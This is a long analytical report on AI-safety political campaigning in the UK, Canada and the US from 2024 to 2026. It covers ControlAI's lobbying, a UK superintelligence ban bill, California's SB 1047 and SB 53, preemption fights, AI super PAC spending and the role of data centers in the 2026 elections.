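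Ten thousand emails spread over 650 constituencies would average about 15 each, which is comparable to the 20 letters that surveyed congressional aides considered influential, if the emails did not all look alike. lgonza argues that emails cannot explain most of the recruitment, because the emailing grew mainly in the second half of 2025. But most of the lawmakers also signed after the middle of 2025. About 23 had signed by mid-May, a third of the roughly 70 people briefed, and the total had passed 100 by the time García Martínez wrote in February.

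ControlAI's records could show whether MPs who received more emails accepted meetings more often. That would be imperfect evidence that the emails led to meetings, since constituencies with many worried voters may also elect more sympathetic MPs.

### From a signature to a bill

Some signatories have also taken action in Parliament. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that raised the threat from superintelligence, one of them specifically about an international moratorium. In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency.

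Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs supported the amendment, about a quarter as many as had signed ControlAI's statement. Data centers would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular exercises, and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. The government did not endorse the plan. In September Lord Clement-Jones, another signatory, proposed a similar amendment in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government has since rejected the idea of a kill switch.

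Sobel introduced a much more ambitious measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on September 8. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. It would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK and let the government monitor and restrict the technologies that lead to it. Offenders could face large fines or prison. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban.

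The bill's definition of superintelligence, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around the human authorities in charge. A regulator would have to judge whether a system had that ability before anyone had seen it used.

This is a private member's bill, one introduced by an MP who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law unless the government supports them and finds time for them. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day Sobel presented the bill that the government would not support it but was considering narrower measures on national security. Parliament scheduled the next stage, the second reading, for November 13, but according to Mondaq the bill was unlikely to get much further.

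More than 70 MPs and peers then wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

This letter is better evidence of commitment than the original statement because it names a bill that the government opposes. About three quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban, if everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement. The share would be smaller if some signatories were new supporters, as they may have been.

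A few allies did most of the work in Parliament. Sobel proposed both the first amendment, which ControlAI helped write, and the bill, which ControlAI drafted. Hall and Deardorff describe this kind of help for allies. Finding Sobel may have helped the campaign more than dozens of other signatures did, though those signatures probably made his bill look less eccentric.

### What changed the prime minister's mind

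By the end of November, the government was treating loss of control of AI as a serious danger. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that a House of Commons committee asked for new legislation and a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training. On November 30, Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and put the subject at the top of the G20 agenda, aiming to agree a "Manchester Compact."

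ControlAI's supporters had asked for G20 action in September, but Burnham's call for global action may have had other causes. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The week before, a cyberattack, apparently carried out with help from AI, had also forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in prominence since he took office in July.

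The campaign may have sped up the prime minister's response, since dozens of his colleagues had already endorsed an idea he could use. But the institute's warning and the attack would have alarmed him without it. The compact also stops well short of a ban. Its principles are that people can control AI, developers are open about risks, independent experts check their work, and the public benefits.

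### The companies' access to ministers

Most of ControlAI's signatories are backbenchers, peers or members of devolved legislatures, who cannot commit the government to anything. AI companies concentrate on the people who can. Using official disclosures, lgonza counted 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its allies from October 2024 to December 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

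The technology department held 314 of these meetings, or about five a week. Google and its AI lab DeepMind met the department's ministers 37 times, while all groups from outside the industry met them 28 times in total.

The totals are only a rough guide to influence. lgonza also reports 8.7 industry voices for each non-industry voice at the technology department, which would imply about 244 industry meetings rather than 314, so the larger figure may include some meetings that belong to neither side. Ministers also have reasons besides safety to meet technology companies, such as investment. However, the records omit meetings with ministers' special advisers and with ordinary MPs.

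Burnham's statement shows how useful this access can be. Two days before he made it, he asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind how worried they were and what governments should do. He planned to speak to OpenAI's chief executive next. Those conversations may well have helped ControlAI, because some company leaders had been calling for a slowdown. But a campaign that relies on company leaders to confirm its warnings could fail if those leaders changed their minds.

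### Eight other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest at recruiting lawmakers, with fewer resources than any comparable campaign. The table below tests the second claim for the campaigns that recruited national lawmakers. It multiplies lgonza's estimates of each campaign's parliamentary staff by the number of years it ran.

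| Campaign | What lawmakers did | Lawmakers | Parliamentary staff-years | Lawmakers per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI risk | 125 | 4 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 6–11 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against climate policies | about 50 | 2–6 | 8–33 |
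| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 35–70 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Joined a caucus | 130+ at its peak | 45–75 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined cross-party groups | 375+ | 240–320 | 1–2 |

ControlAI did well, but Zero Hour may have done better with its small staff while asking lawmakers to back a specific bill. People's Pledge won the support of 87 MPs in a year. Only about 47 of ControlAI's signatories are MPs, and it recruited them less than half as fast as People's Pledge did.

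lgonza rates ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, like Zero Hour's. Yet the post's own example of a high commitment is publicly backing specific legislation, which the ControlAI statement doesn't do.

ControlAI deserves credit for starting with an unfamiliar issue. When it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. By contrast, Zero Hour launched after Parliament had passed a climate law and adopted a net zero emissions target. People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a public that already favored a referendum by 61%, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days.

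The Big Ask is near the bottom of the table, although it achieved its aim. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 to demand a law with binding limits on emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or roughly 300 per constituency, and more than 100 other organizations joined the campaign. 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which does little more than record which MPs support an idea. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, which became the Climate Change Act in November 2008.

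This is the most encouraging precedent for a campaign aimed at both lawmakers and the public, because the letters came alongside the work of an estimated 10 to 20 parliamentary staff. It doesn't prove that the letters caused the law, since most people had already accepted by 2005 that climate change was real. But it shows that signatures per staff-year are a poor measure of success, because a funder who used them to choose between campaigns would have passed over the one that changed the law.

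Greenpeace's 2023 Climate Vote campaign had far more money and people but achieved less in Parliament. Its 2,500 trained volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors, and it collected 223,737 pledges from voters. Yet candidates received only 10,315 emails, about one for every 22 pledges. lgonza takes this as a sign that public support is hard to turn into commitments from politicians, a problem that direct briefings avoid. The comparison is a little unfair to Greenpeace, because a pledge is meant to matter on election day, whether or not the voter also emails a candidate. ControlAI faces a similar problem later, when it has to turn signatures into laws.

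The eighth comparison, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign, persuaded 1,152 local councillors to sign a pledge in about two months of 2025, using an online form and activists it had recruited over decades. That would be thousands of signatories per staff-year. A large existing movement can collect signatures quickly when news makes its issue urgent, and PauseAI UK is preparing for such a moment.

A campaign can lose much of its parliamentary support in one election. After 15 years of work, the Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 Conservative MPs, but the 2024 election cut that to 49. ControlAI is partly protected because its supporters come from several parties, and nearly half of those in Westminster sit in the House of Lords, whose members don't face elections. However, peers have less power than MPs.

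All of these comparisons are with well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which makes ControlAI's record look more impressive. But a fair estimate of what a new campaign can expect would also take forgotten ones into account.

### Canada and the United States

In Canada, one ControlAI staff member, the AI researcher Samuel Buteau, leads the work. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 members of parliament and senators in just over nine months. That is about 160 lawmakers per staff-year, four times the rate of meetings in Britain. By August 2026, ControlAI had more than 30 Canadian supporters.

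If all those supporters came from the briefings, the conversion rate was at most about a quarter. Canadian lawmakers may be harder to persuade, or many may not have decided yet. ControlAI's newer Canadian campaign also asks for a ban on superintelligence rather than regulation. The briefings did help bring about a series of parliamentary hearings, where ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and other advocates testified.

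The US campaign had about 1.2 full-time staff. In around nine months they briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, so most meetings were with aides. CREDO's volunteers also met mostly with aides when they asked for congressional meetings in 2013. In Britain, nine in ten introductory briefings included the parliamentarian, so the British cost per lawmaker would be a poor guide to spending in Washington.

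The opposition is also much larger there. García Martínez quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Many of them work on taxes or competition law rather than AI safety, but they already know the offices that ControlAI is trying to reach. In September, Sanders and Casar introduced their bills to ban superintelligence, and the bills are now before congressional committees, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Nothing published shows how much ControlAI's briefings contributed to the bills.

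The Center for AI Policy, a Washington nonprofit that also briefed Congress, lobbied for strong AI safety laws until 2025, when it closed because it could not find enough funding. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, wrote about his experience in posts under the name Mass_Driver, which García Martínez quotes. He reported that people in at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a congressional district office asked him for material to help explain what a data center is.

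His experience supports Alfour's claim that many policymakers have heard very little about AI, and shows that a campaign can find an audience that needs information and still run out of money. The center's closure is weak evidence about whether briefings work, because donors rather than legislators decided its future. But it does mean that ControlAI's record comes from a group that stayed open when another closed. A group collecting signatories can report progress to donors each month, while one working on the details of a bill may have no countable results for years.

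### Signatures, videos and letters from the public

Campaigns aimed at the public produce bigger numbers, but it is harder to connect those numbers to anything a legislator has done.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 136,000 people had signed by spring 2026, according to a volunteer's *cheat sheet* for meetings with legislators. That is about two thirds as many people as wrote letters for the Big Ask, whose supporters were all in one country.

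The cheat sheet lists the total number of signatories among the statistics to mention in meetings, which may be the figure's main use. It can reassure a legislator that the concern is respectable, but it doesn't show how many signatories live in her district or would vote on the issue.

Petitions rarely spread without an organization to promote them. One on the UK Parliament's website, asking for international coordination on superintelligence, had 63 signatures in June 2026. It needed 10,000 for a government response and 100,000 for Parliament to consider a debate. ControlAI's campaign led to two debates in the Lords with the support of just over 100 lawmakers, about a thousandth of the number of signatures the petition needed to be considered for debate.

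ControlAI has also worked with online content creators, who published 14 videos about superintelligence by January 2026. The creators' subscriber counts add up to more than 20 million, but this total doesn't measure how many people watched, because subscribers skip many videos and some follow several of the creators. ControlAI's headline results include neither views nor costs, so they can't be used to update the earlier model's cost of 2p per viewer.

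By January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the US and UK had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to lawmakers, about five each. If the videos had reached all 20 million subscribers and had prompted all 30,000 people to write, 0.15% of the audience would have acted, compared with 0.01% in the earlier model. The real share could be higher, because fewer people watched, or lower, because many of those who wrote found the tools some other way.

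At the earlier model's prices, recruiting 30,000 writers would cost £6 million if the campaign first had to persuade people, and £90,000 if much of the public was already concerned. An organization with fewer than 15 staff is unlikely to have spent £6 million, which suggests that it mostly recruited people who were already worried or easy to convince.

PauseAI's aims are harder to measure with totals like these, because it wants people who keep working for years. PauseAI UK's target is 20 dedicated volunteers in each constituency. As a rough comparison, ControlAI's British mailing list has about 50,000 people, or 77 per constituency, so the target equals about a quarter of the list. The list has produced only about one email for every five subscribers, and sending one email is a much smaller commitment than PauseAI UK wants.

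Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* reports that in 2025 more than 60,000 people, an average of about 1,200 per state, urged senators to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate rejected the moratorium shortly afterwards, but nobody has measured how much the campaign contributed. The groups behind it included Encode and Mothers Against Media Addiction, so it is better evidence for Sherman's strategy of recruiting worried parents than for a campaign about extinction.

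## AI bills and elections, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024 the California legislature passed a bill on catastrophic AI risk that most voters seemed to support and most of the state's large AI companies opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom then had to decide whether to sign it.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February. It applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. The attorney general could have sued companies that broke these rules. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

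AIPI polled Californians three times that summer and found support rising from 59% to 70%. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against, after warning respondents that startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars and that companies might leave the state. Few Californians would have known the bill's details without a pollster's summary, so both polls largely measured reactions to their sponsors' descriptions. Newsom could reasonably infer that voters liked the idea of safety rules, but not that they would remember what he did with this bill.

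OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did eight of California's Democratic members of Congress and, separately, the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. Supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

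In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill regulated only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. If he meant it, he was acting as a trustee in Burke's sense, using his own judgment rather than following public opinion. But the veto left the largest models unregulated too, which gives some reason to doubt his objection. He also noted in the message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. Pelosi's opposition let him veto the bill without breaking with his party, and term limits prevented him from running for governor again.

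Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it creates no general duty to prevent disasters. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, and the new bill followed their emphasis on transparency. Anthropic endorsed it, and the rest of the industry fought it much less than the vetoed bill.

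Safety rules were popular in both years, so public opinion can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. SB 53 was milder and drew weaker opposition. SB 1047 may still have helped, because its veto led to the expert group and it made SB 53 look moderate. But a modest bill might have passed in 2024, a year earlier.

### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. Arnold's theory predicts that legislators will put such provisions in large bills, because voters can hardly blame a member for one clause in a thousand pages.

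In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Technology companies lobbied for the moratorium, while 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and the parents' and children's groups behind the campaign of 60,000 messages objected to it. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, found that voters opposed it by about three to one. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

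Senators opposed the moratorium less strongly than that margin suggests. The outcome depended on a few wavering Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations, had agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then abandoned the deal. Once the moratorium was certain to fail, its supporters gained nothing by defending it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

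Voters' opinions, pressure from governors and their own belief in states' rights all gave those Republicans reason to vote the same way. The vote therefore matched public opinion, but nobody can say how much public opinion influenced it. Governors may have had more influence than voters, because they had a direct interest in keeping their powers and could phone senators themselves. The result does show that the industry can lose when it has to defend an unpopular measure on its own in a recorded vote.

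Supporters of *preemption*, in which federal rules override state ones, then tried other routes:

- In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Fortune (2025) noted that off-year elections the month before had already shown signs of a backlash against AI.
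- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."
- In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's.

None of these was a law passed by Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. They still had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the same year, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

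Preemption has also gained supporters in Congress by being paired with safety rules. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers of the largest models, and would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's SB 53 covers roughly the same subjects, so the act could undo much of what campaigners had won there, even though it does more for federal AI safety than any other bill.

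### Alex Bores's defeat

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on advanced AI as a state assembly member, ran in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June 2026. Think Big spent more than $8 million against him, mostly with money from the super PAC Leading the Future, according to federal records reviewed by Scripps News. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates.) Public First, a rival network that favors stricter rules, spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit. Bores lost the primary and blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat.

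Outside groups spent almost twice as much to help Bores as to defeat him, so his loss is a poor example of industry money overwhelming a candidate. The attacks may still have worked. Primary voters can't choose by party, so advertising can influence them more than it can in a general election, and a damaging claim may cost less to spread than to rebut. Or the two sides' spending may have canceled out, and Bores lost for other reasons. Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring from the seat, favored a former aide, Micah Lasher.

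The result is even weaker evidence of what voters thought of AI rules. Some of Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores over his old job at the data company Palantir and its work for immigration enforcement, which suggests that the industry's strategists did not expect his AI law to lose him votes.

Leading the Future presumably also wanted to frighten other legislators. Nobody has measured whether it did, but the victory hurt the group. AI safety advocates mobilized in response, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

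### What the two super PAC networks bought

NDTV Profit and Scripps News together give the fullest account of the two networks' money and results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter AI oversight |
| Main funders | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei, other AI safety advocates |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million, half from Anthropic |
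| Money spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Other reported totals for Leading the Future differ because reporters counted different things. The group announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025 (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*) and later claimed $140 million in commitments. Federal records showed $125 million in donations, and the group had spent less than half of that. One of its two uncalled races was Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* later listed her opponent among the winners, so the group's final record is at most 42 of 48.

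Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, compared with 59% for Public First, but it often backed candidates in safe seats who would have won without its support. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both groups also largely stayed out of the general election.

The main exception was South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Building the Future, a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent heavily to keep the Republican senator Darline Graham in office, but she lost. Miller and colleagues put the amount at $4.8 million across two campaign arms, while NDTV Profit reported more than $4.1 million, perhaps from earlier filings.

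Campaign money does not appear to have reliably secured winners' public support for their donors' positions on AI. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails."

Campaign money may buy access, as Kalla and Broockman found in an experiment with donors, and access is more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The group's donors can succeed by keeping 41 senators opposed or undecided, whereas Public First has to win at almost every stage.

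### Forty of 41 local votes

On November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counts 41 contests, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The side that wanted limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of certain developments.

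News reports give several other totals, most of which are compatible with this one. Chen's *Election results 2026* reports 46 of 47, including six votes from earlier in the year. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* reports at least 33, based on another tracker that had not yet counted every contest. NDTV Profit's figure of 43 cities matches none of these.

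The New Republic's headline is also wrong about what people voted on. Cities, villages and counties voted, not states, and only five of the measures were complete bans. Another 12 were partial bans, three were six-month moratoriums, and nine of the 41 had no legal force. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and many of its limits apply only to large facilities, such as those that use more than 25 megawatts of electricity.

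The margins were often large. In Ohio, Trenton passed its limit with 80% of the vote and Perry approved its measure with 87%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). These communities are not a representative sample of the country, since a town votes on data centers only if someone there already opposes one. But national polls point the same way. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford also said, in the webinar Mills reported on, that Democratic and Republican areas had voted similarly.

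This is also a successful case of mobilization. A coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen Ohio communities draft ballot measures, which let people who already disliked a project vote on it directly, without needing a legislator to agree with them. A campaign about superintelligence can't easily copy this approach, because no town can ban superintelligence.

### What the exit polls measured

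*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. People who argue that AI decided the election now usually cite the combined 56%.

The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports that NBC planned to interview voters at more than 450 polling places in 15 states with close Senate races, and expected over 75,000 responses, including those by phone and online. With a sample that large, chance hardly affects the 56%, but the figure is hard to interpret.

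The question, as these reports describe it, combined AI and data centers. Someone who opposes a noisy data center in her town, someone who fears human extinction from AI, and an enthusiast who wants more data centers would all have answered "crucial." CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* likewise reports that over half of voters considered the subject a major factor, but describes it as "AI data centers," which is narrower. American broadcasters have often shared exit poll interviews, so the CBS figure may not be independent confirmation.

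Voters could also call as many issues crucial as they liked. In CNN's final data, 62% of people who voted for Democratic House candidates called government corruption crucial and 59% called the cost of living crucial, according to Scripps News. Fewer than 30% called AI data centers crucial, about the same share as for immigration enforcement. CBS News also says data centers were not the most crucial issue. The Cato Institute, which opposes heavy regulation, notes that AI ranked last in several of NBC's exit polls.

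Very few people chose AI when pollsters made them pick among issues. Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal told the webinar that AI came last among the factors that drove people's votes in his post-election poll. Cato cites an October New York Times/Siena poll, and Echelon Insights (2026) had asked voters for their top two issues in June.

| What the pollster asked | Share choosing AI |
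|---|---|
| Was this crucial or a major factor in your vote? (NBC, with data centers) | 56% |
| Was this crucial to your vote? (NBC, with data centers) | 23% |
| What are your top two issues? (Echelon Insights) | 4% |
| What drove your vote? (Cygnal) | 1% |
| What is the most important issue in deciding your vote? (New York Times/Siena, with data centers) | under 1% |

CNN's exit poll also asked voters for their single top issue, and 39% chose the economy. AI was not one of the six options, so the poll has no AI figure to add to this table.

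State results are another reason to doubt that campaigning on data centers made the issue matter more to voters. In Ohio and Texas, where Democrats attacked their opponents over data centers, 55% and 57% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, almost the same as the national figure. In Mississippi, 53% did.

Opposition didn't always change votes either. CBS News found that most Republicans did not want a data center nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. The exit polls can't show how many people switched, but it was certainly far fewer than 56%. They could still have decided close races, and a legislator who won by 2 points has reason to worry about even the 1% in Buchanan's poll.

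### Governor Abbott's reversal

Politicians noticed the anger before the election. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes a Washington Post study in which candidates' online posts about data centers went from mostly positive in 2024 to strongly negative in 2026. Candidates in both parties became more negative, and Republicans ended up more negative than Democrats even though their president supported the industry.

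In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development." In 2026, as opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that the state was still issuing some, and Texas shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and promised a real moratorium. She defeated him.

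This is the clearest example of responsiveness in these two years. Abbott had strong reasons to side with industry and his party, but he moved toward voters on an issue that had become salient. The case also fits Mayhew's account of position-taking, since Abbott's announcement went well beyond what his agencies did. Texas voters then exercised selection as well as accountability by replacing Abbott, who had changed his position, with a governor who had campaigned on the new one.

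It is unclear whether the issue lost Abbott the election. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs an AI safety group, thinks Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier and more firmly, but doubts he would have won, given the size of the defeat. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, also grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached, and he won. But Shapiro is a Democrat, and 2026 was a disastrous year for Republicans nearly everywhere.

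Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology policy group, called the election a "referendum on Trump and his economy" and dismissed talk of an AI election as "wish-casting." An investment analyst quoted by the Free Press Journal thought it looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. Kovacevich has the better evidence, because 98% of Democratic House voters disapproved of Trump while fewer than 30% called data centers crucial. The two explanations overlap, since data centers gave Democrats a local way to talk about electricity prices and Trump's closeness to rich technology executives.

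In an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centers were more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers, writing in Talking Points Memo, suggest that the industry's unpopularity hurt Republicans. But voters who already liked Democrats may also have turned against data centers because the party was attacking them, as Lenz found with Social Security. A better test would compare the swing in counties with new data centers to the swing in similar counties without them.

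### From data centers to catastrophic risk

Respondents to the August survey also explained their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up most often, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%. Only 10% mentioned the cost of utilities, although electricity bills are the usual explanation for the opposition. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale use. A campaign on catastrophic risk could recruit this last group most easily.

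The rest may be harder. According to CNN's data, 88% of Democratic House voters would oppose a data center in their community, but only 65% thought AI would mostly hurt society. So at least 23% of these voters would oppose a data center without holding that view of AI. CBS News found that people who expect AI to do harm are more likely to oppose data centers, but that doesn't mean opposing a data center makes someone worry about AI.

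Some of the anger is about something vaguer than either subject. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the webinar that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Young union members in Michigan told him they feared for careers they had barely started. He admitted that his party has no robust set of policies to offer them. A campaign could present rules on dangerous AI as one way to regain control, but the sponsor of almost any technology bill could say the same about their bill.

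As Leicht feared, legislators can also respond to this anger without addressing AI safety. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that, despite warnings of an existential threat, the only action Congress could plausibly take on AI before the election was a weak measure on electricity costs. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

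Local limits might reduce catastrophic risk directly by slowing the construction of computing power, but probably not by much. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and the National Law Review expects existing facilities to become more valuable as they face less new competition. Companies can also build in other states or abroad, and Cato mentions Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

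A few politicians have connected data centers to the wider risks of AI. William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centers and also called for a pause in AI development. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia accused technology leaders of building bunkers while warning that their work could cause human extinction. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, will also join the House. Public First supported both. Opposition to data centers may therefore advance AI regulation more by helping to elect people who already want stricter rules than by changing what voters demand.

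### Moves since the election

The new Congress meets in January with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). So far its members have mostly promised investigations. Senator Ed Markey predicted that technology companies would need to "plant new forests" for the subpoenas. Representative Casar, co-sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, wants one of the House majority's top priorities to be protecting jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires".

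Congress has not settled which committees would write AI rules. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had left open the idea of a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats kept Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee. A campaign may not know for months which committee chairs to brief.

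The most important change for AI safety came from Trahan, who published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. The revised act would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. She has not released the full text, and courts may have to decide which laws count as more protective. The election gave her party control of the House, so she had less need to offer the industry preemption in exchange for votes. Voters probably influenced this change only indirectly, by choosing the majority, since hardly any can have had an opinion on preemption clauses.

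State legislatures may act first. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers earlier this year but plans to bring it back. He opposes broad federal preemption, but according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

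A federal law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to keep legislation mild. If every Democrat supported a frontier safety bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto would then take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, if every member voted. The bill on electricity costs already has enough support in the Senate to override a veto.
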